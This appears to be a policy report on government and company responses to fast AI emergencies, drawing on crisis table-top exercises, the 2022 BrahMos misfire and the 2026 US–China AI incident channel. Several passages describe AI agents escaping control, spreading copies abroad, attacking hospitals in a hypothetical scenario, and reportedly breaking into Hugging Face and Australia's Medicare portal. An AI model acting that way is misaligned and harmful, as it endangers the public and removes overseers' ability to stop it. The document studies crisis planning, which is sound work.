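RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

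The participants disagreed most over attribution, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. They wanted to mobilise forces around Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if an AI agent had escaped. So they looked for "no-regret" actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might control. These are good candidates for a list of pre-approved first actions, though isolating a data centre can hurt its other users. Participants also wanted a list of which infrastructure to disconnect first and a back-channel to China that both sides had set up beforehand.

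Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four groups, and analysts filled the other 33. In the third run, only one of the 12 participants had government experience. The scenario also named the culprit after a week, so the exercise could not measure how long it would take to find them.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the state had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

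Without an agreed threshold, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis. They had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them, and found international negotiations too slow to help. They were also reluctant to act against a company their government had promoted, since that meant admitting a failure. A protocol could reduce this reluctance by giving the power to declare an emergency to an agency that does not fund AI companies.

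These exercises show where people hesitated, but they do not prove that a protocol would work, because the participants had none to test. Smith and colleagues plan future runs in which participants receive and criticise ready-made playbooks. That would show whether experienced officials find the instructions usable, though an unannounced call to real duty staff at three in the morning would be a harder test.

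### A 24-hour emergency with and without a protocol

In an invented case, a customer's AI agent runs on a model from a company in country A. It attacks a network of 12 hospitals in country B, disrupting the first at hour 0 and another every two hours. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- The company receives an alert at hour 2. It shows the agent sending suspicious commands to addresses in country B, but not that they belong to hospitals.
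- Investigators establish at hour 20 that the agent caused the outages.
- The hospitals take the failures for an ordinary fault, and disconnect from outside networks only after a warning.
- Suspending the agent stops it completely.
- Without a protocol, the duty engineer may not suspend a customer. She reaches a manager after three hours, and the manager waits for proof. After the suspension, the company needs 90 minutes to find a contact in B, and B needs four hours to check the message and get the hospitals disconnected.
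- With a protocol, the engineer has 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm and must otherwise suspend the agent. She sends a prepared message to B's duty officer half an hour later. B's hospitals disconnect within two hours of receiving it.

| Step | Without a protocol | With a protocol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company receives the alert | 2:00 | 2:00 |
| Someone with authority to suspend the agent knows | 5:00 | 2:00 |
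| Company suspends the agent | 20:30 | 2:30 |
| Message reaches country B | 22:00 | 3:00 |
| Hospitals disconnect | 26:00 | 5:00 |
| Investigators attribute the attack | 20:00 | 20:00 |
| Hospitals disrupted | 11 | 2 |

The protocol spares nine hospitals, all because the company suspends the agent 18 hours sooner. The message to B would matter if the suspension failed, perhaps because the agent had left ordinary programs running inside the hospitals' network. In that case, three hospitals would be harmed before the rest disconnected at hour 5, compared with all 12 without the protocol.

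Much of the protocol's benefit depends on the assumption that the manager would otherwise wait for proof. If a bolder manager had suspended the agent at hour 7 on suspicion alone, the agent would have disrupted four hospitals, only two more than under the protocol. A written rule helps most where people would otherwise be cautious, and the European exercises suggest that many officials would be.

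A protocol that begins with an alert cannot make the alert arrive sooner. If the agent needed ten minutes for each hospital instead of two hours, it would disrupt the twelfth at 1:50, ten minutes before the company knew, and the protocol would not protect any of them. The protocol also does not repair the two hospitals already hit, and those repairs may take days. The example keeps attribution at hour 20 in both versions, although B's technicians might find a match sooner if they had the technical traces from hour 3.

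Acting on suspicion could cause needless disruption, because the commands might be part of a security test that the hospitals had ordered. The customer would then lose some hours of work, which is tolerable, but 12 hospitals might have gone back to paper records needlessly. B's protocol could reduce this disruption by telling hospitals to search for the traces first and to disconnect only where they find them. The search would take time, and a hospital that missed the traces would stay exposed.

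### Do plans only fit the last crisis?

Emergency planners tend to prepare for what has already happened. A protocol written after July 2026 would probably assume an agent that runs on one company's computers and that the company can switch off. The European exercises showed that such a plan could quickly become useless. In the second half of the exercises, a competitor released a model as capable as FlowGPT, with few safeguards, for anyone to download. Shamir and colleagues report that this removed the leverage governments had in the first half.

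The usual reply is that contacts and authority remain useful even when the emergency differs from the scenario. Tang compared AI emergencies to earthquakes, when nobody consults the organisation chart and it matters more that people have held drills and neighbours can reach each other. Tang wants a regional network of AI crisis contacts in Asia, built on existing associations of cybersecurity teams. Those teams already exchange warnings about many kinds of attack, so they would not need a new contact list for each new kind of AI.

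Part of the protocol would still work if the agent ran on a downloaded model. Country B's duty officer could still receive a warning, and hospital managers could still disconnect their own networks. In the example, these steps alone would limit the damage to three hospitals if someone sent the warning at hour 3. But with no provider watching the agent, there might be no alert at hour 2, and the hospitals would have to notice the attack themselves. Some of the contacts might also be unreachable. Participants in one of RAND's runs pointed out that an agent spreading through the world's networks would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications.

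Planners can therefore keep the parts of a protocol that depend on a particular scenario short and easy to replace. The contact list, the deputies and each official's authority over their own systems can stay the same between versions. Exercises should sometimes remove the action everyone is counting on, as the European ones did, because a team that has only practised switching off a provider's model may not know what to do when there is no provider to call.

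## What diplomacy does after a fast incident: the 2022 BrahMos launch and the 2026 US–China AI channel

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile flew for less than seven minutes, and India took two days to publicly admit the launch. Both countries have nuclear weapons and had hotlines for clearing up such misunderstandings. No fighting followed, but the two governments still had to settle what had happened and who should investigate. The United States and China would have to do the same after a fast AI emergency, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for it.

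### The missile and the two days after it

The missile flew for 406 seconds, including 224 in Pakistani airspace, according to the Pakistani military figures in The Caravan's *Playing with Fire* (2022). It came down near the city of Mian Channu, 124 km inside Pakistan, where it damaged some homes but hurt nobody. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* estimates that a 15-minute missile flight leaves time for a hotline call, but a flight of two to five minutes does not. Pakistan had less than four minutes after the missile crossed the border, so no call could have helped while it was in the air.

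A call from Delhi just after the landing could have helped, because Pakistani commanders might still have been deciding how to respond. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed sources who said that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India, then held back because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong. Pakistan could hardly have done all that in four minutes.

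Bloomberg's sources said India did not use the hotline between the two armies' top commanders. Indian air force officials instead shut down their missile systems to prevent further launches. That was the right first step, because India would have struggled to explain a second missile as an accident, but someone else could have called Pakistan in the meantime.

Some Indian officials dispute this account. Unnamed Indian sources claimed in an article that India had informed Pakistan well before Pakistan announced the incident. Pakistani officials deny receiving a message by any route, and CASS, a Pakistani research institute, pointed out in response to the article that India's official statements do not mention one. Pakistan does not seem to have called India either. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) concluded that both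 states failed to use their hotlines.

Part of the reason may be that the best-known hotline connects the two armies, while the missile and the people who knew about the launch belonged to the Indian air force. The army chiefs of operations normally use the line to discuss troop movements and shooting across the border, though in February 2021 they had also promised to use it for "any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding", which fits a stray missile.

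Pakistan's military announced the incident on 10 March. Its spokesman described the missile as "certainly unarmed" and left India to explain it. India said nothing publicly that day, and a US congressional staffer told The Caravan that officials at the Indian embassy in Washington had dismissed Pakistan's claim as a fabrication. India's defence ministry confirmed the launch on 11 March, about 48 hours after it happened, according to *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022). The delay was about 425 times the missile's flight time.

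DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) says the ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, called the event "deeply regrettable" and ordered an inquiry. According to CISS, another Pakistani institute, Pakistan protested that India had broken international law and on 12 March demanded a joint investigation. India kept to its own inquiry and dismissed three air force officers. One challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court, where the government's lawyer said the misfire "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

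India's dismissal of three officers suggests that its first explanation was incomplete, since governments do not usually dismiss officers over a purely technical fault. A government that sends an early warning about an AI agent would be wise to admit the event without committing to a cause.

### Restraint, luck or communication?

India's public explanation probably came too late to influence Pakistan's decision not to fire, but Pakistan had evidence of its own. In South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell*, O'Donnell noted that there were no matching Indian troop movements or intercepted messages, which suggested an accident. Petrov reasoned similarly in 1983 when he doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

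Luck made restraint easier. Scientific American notes that the missile carried no warhead, that the countries were at peace, and that the BrahMos is apparently not designed for nuclear weapons. Bloomberg's Indian sources described a narrower escape, in which the missile did not arm itself because it failed to reach its intended destination. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) argues that the same accident could have been catastrophic during the 2019 crisis, when India had bombed Pakistani territory.

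Restraint therefore seems to have prevented retaliation on the first evening, when Pakistan had no deaths to avenge. Communication helped only later. The Stimson Center credits India's expressions of regret and its promise of an inquiry with helping to keep the accident from becoming a crisis.

India's silence also added to suspicion about the launch. A year of calm on the border did not persuade everyone that it was an accident. Writers for the Atlantic Council suggested that Indian personnel might have fired on purpose, to lure Pakistan into mobilising or to test its air defences, and cited the silent hotline as support. They offer little evidence for this, but a Pakistani commander could have had the same suspicion on 9 March, and a prompt call would have weakened it.

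The accident did not lead to new rules either. Under a 2005 agreement, India and Pakistan give each other at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, and analysts wanted to extend this to cruise missiles. The extension would have helped with planned tests but not with accidents, which cannot be announced in advance. A duty to report an accidental launch within minutes would have been more useful.

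By March 2024, India and Pakistan still had no new agreement on cruise missiles. According to the Stimson Center, India did not want to admit that Pakistan's criticism was right, or to weaken its own claim that its cruise missiles are not nuclear weapons. Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House expect an AI crisis to make states more willing to accept binding rules, but the BrahMos case suggests that a near miss may not be enough to do so.

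In May 2025 India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistan, during what Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* calls the most serious military crisis between the two countries in decades. According to Herald Goa's *Moment of Crisis*, they reached a ceasefire after four days through direct talks over a military hotline, with diplomatic efforts behind the scenes. The two sides consulted about a war they both knew they were fighting, although in 2022 neither had told the other about the unexpected launch.

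### How the US–China channel came about

The first official AI talks between the United States and China, held in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

In May 2026 the two governments explored reviving talks on an emergency channel. Officials quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) attributed this to shared alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model. They began these discussions two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the intrusion cannot have prompted the idea. It may have made an agreement more urgent, but neither government has said so.

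After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talked about setting up a "protocol" to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed only an "intergovernmental dialogue", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

The first round of that dialogue took place in the United States in September. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led it, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the AI exchanges were part of consultations on trade. The link to trade talks gives the dialogue senior leaders who meet regularly, but a quarrel over tariffs could delay work on AI emergencies.

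The governments announced their agreement at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
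| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | The two countries agreed to establish one for SI incidents | The two countries agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China kept the ordinary term. The difference is harmless if both terms mean the same thing. But if American officials later took "super intelligence" to mean only the most capable models, China might expect a warning about a simple trading program when the United States did not think it had to send one.

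Both governments agreed to establish a channel, which does not mean that one is open. On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to continue the talks but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

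Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips. China opposed the restriction, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, but by 4 December there appeared to be no public report that it had taken place.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

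The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then described a narrower rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports both statements.

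Under the first version, a ship's crew might have to approve each shot at an incoming missile, whereas under the second, an admiral might approve an operation in the morning and leave the software to choose hundreds of targets that afternoon. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the question of whether approving a whole operation is enough.

According to VOA, no written statement issued after the meeting contained the understanding. In the account published by the Chinese newspaper Global Times (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should keep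 control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

An understanding like this could slow a flash war if both militaries followed it. But as long as only Bessent has described it, a Chinese officer has no text to follow, and an American officer who sees a Chinese drone fire cannot assume that a person gave the order.

### What the public knows about the channel

Neither government has published a response time or a list of incidents that would require a message. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The details may exist in private, but an AI company cannot prepare for a procedure it does not know about.

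Outside experts have suggested triggers for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

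A break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's test if it happened in China, but probably not Chan's, because it did little direct harm. The choice of test affects how many messages would go through the channel. OpenAI alone had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents by October 2026. If a large share of such cases went through a channel meant for emergencies, officials might miss an urgent one. But if the governments waited until an incident had closed a hospital, the warning would come too late to prevent the closure.

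Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes to house the channel in civilian agencies, because political disputes are especially likely to interrupt military contacts. It would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other mechanisms. This division makes sense once officials know who is responsible. Until then, they could use the channel to discuss the incident, and move the discussion elsewhere if it turned out to be an attack.

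Triolo also said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule. Under California's SB 53, companies report to state officials, who would have to tell Washington before Washington could tell Beijing. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. Without a reporting requirement, the two governments could have nothing to share through the channel until a company chose to report an incident.

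Triolo expects the line to need technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutions. They would have to understand a company's log and judge within minutes whether to pass it on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says news of an incident that affected nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The staff would therefore also need a way to contact them at any hour.

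### The slower tasks and their deadlines

After an AI emergency has done most of its harm, governments still have several tasks. The times in the table are rough judgements.

| Task | What closes the opportunity | Rough time available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denying intent | The other side decides on a response | Minutes to hours |
| Preventing retaliation | A counterattack begins | Hours to days |
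| Stopping copies still running abroad | The copies spread beyond reach | Hours to days |
| Sharing fixes | Other attackers find the same flaw | Hours to days |
| Agreeing on attribution | Logs and other evidence disappear | Weeks to months |
| Compensating victims | Legal time limits, or victims going out of business | Months to years |
| Writing new rules | Politicians lose interest | Months to years |

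A denial of intent is more credible if the other side can check part of it. Suppose an American company's agents are attacking Chinese ports. The US government could give China the addresses the agents are using and the minute when the company will shut them down. If the attacks stop at that minute, China knows that the message came from someone who controls the agents. That alone does not prove the attack was an accident, because a government that had ordered it could also stop it. After the BrahMos launch, Pakistan could look for Indian troop movements to test whether the launch was an accident, but China may have no similar way to check what an American company intended.

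Alexander George, an American political scientist who studied Cold War crises, advised leaders to build pauses into military action so that both sides have time to exchange signals, assess them and decide. Governments can slow their own responses to an AI agent even though diplomats cannot slow the agent itself. For example, China might delay a counterattack for 12 hours while the United States sends an update every two hours.

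Waiting is hardest when delay is dangerous. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, describes the long-standing worry that military plans could escalate a crisis faster than leaders can manage it, and warns that India might feel pressure to strike Pakistani missiles before they leave their garrisons. Likewise, China would be unlikely to wait while the agents were still closing its ports. The company would have to stop the agents first, so George's advice depends on a fast technical response as well as patient leaders.

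Diplomacy could do most to limit the original harm when copies of an escaped AI agent are still running abroad. An American company can switch off its own servers, but it cannot order a Chinese data centre to shut down the copies running there. Suppose three copies are running in China and the number doubles every six hours. Chinese officials would have six copies to find if they acted on a request after six hours, and 768 if they acted after 48 hours.

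The US government might hesitate to send that request because doing so would tell its main rival where to find a working copy of one of the best US models. Chinese officials might keep the copy instead of deleting it. The two governments could agree beforehand on how to prove deletion, though nobody can prove that no second copy exists. In a real emergency, Washington might have to accept losing the model to China to stop it from running.

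Sharing a fix can also tip off attackers, so the usual practice is to tell the software's maker first and publish the fix quickly. Waiting for certainty has drawbacks too, as with OpenAI's silence about the Medicare portal.

Attribution can take much longer, as with NotPetya, but the evidence has to be saved early. If a cloud company deletes its logs after 30 days, investigators who start on day 40 may find nothing. A government could therefore ask on the first day for logs to be preserved, without accusing anyone.

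A joint inquiry, which Pakistan demanded after the BrahMos launch, would be even harder to arrange after an AI emergency. An American developer would not want Chinese investigators reading its code, and China would object to an inquiry on American terms. A Chinese expert quoted in AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue* supports exchanges on incident reporting but rejects "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defines alone. Each government might instead investigate its own systems and exchange technical traces with the other, perhaps with a neutral laboratory to compare them. Either side could still hide something, but its account would have to fit the traces the other side already held.

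Compensation was legally simpler in the BrahMos case because the missile belonged to the Indian state. Under international law, governments are not normally responsible for everything a private company does, though they may be at fault for failing to prevent serious harm. A hospital in China harmed by an American developer's AI might therefore have to sue the developer in an American court. A government could speed up compensation by paying the victims first and recovering the money from the company, without admitting that it had ordered anything.

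Diplomats have the most time to negotiate new rules. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin (2026), argues that the US–China dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties could prevent some emergencies, which no warning channel can do, but agreeing on them would take far longer than agreeing on a contact list.

### A symbol or a habit?

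Sceptics can point out that the BrahMos crisis ended without a call on any of several hotlines, so adding another does not guarantee that rivals will talk. A rival may also refuse to answer. The Pentagon said that China declined a call with the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A rival who does answer may not believe the message. Leaders can announce a channel after a summit, but without triggers, known staff or a duty to report, it is of little use to a duty officer.

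The limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the US–China relationship can bear, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported in December that the two militaries were meeting regularly, including two days of talks on crisis communications in early November. But a memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

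The opposing view is that officials have to get used to talking before they have anything urgent to discuss. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Regular contact teaches officials who answers, how quickly and with what authority. And if American officials already call their Chinese counterparts every week, a midnight call is more likely to be taken as a warning than as a threat.

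The Indian and Pakistani armies already had such a habit in 2022, so their silence after the BrahMos launch is stronger evidence against relying on habit alone. Their practice covered border incidents and failed when another service made the mistake. The US–China dialogue has a similar gap. The US Treasury and a Chinese vice premier lead it, but the first people to notice a dangerous AI agent will probably work at an AI company, and they have no public guidance on whom to call.

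The sceptics are therefore probably right about the first hours of an emergency, at least until the governments fill that gap. Even an informal channel could still help in the following days, because officials could use it to preserve evidence, deny intent or ask for time. Experts told VOA that exchanging information about recent incidents would be a good start. The United States could send China a factual account of how the Hugging Face agents escaped, in the format it would use for a warning, and see how long Beijing takes to reply.
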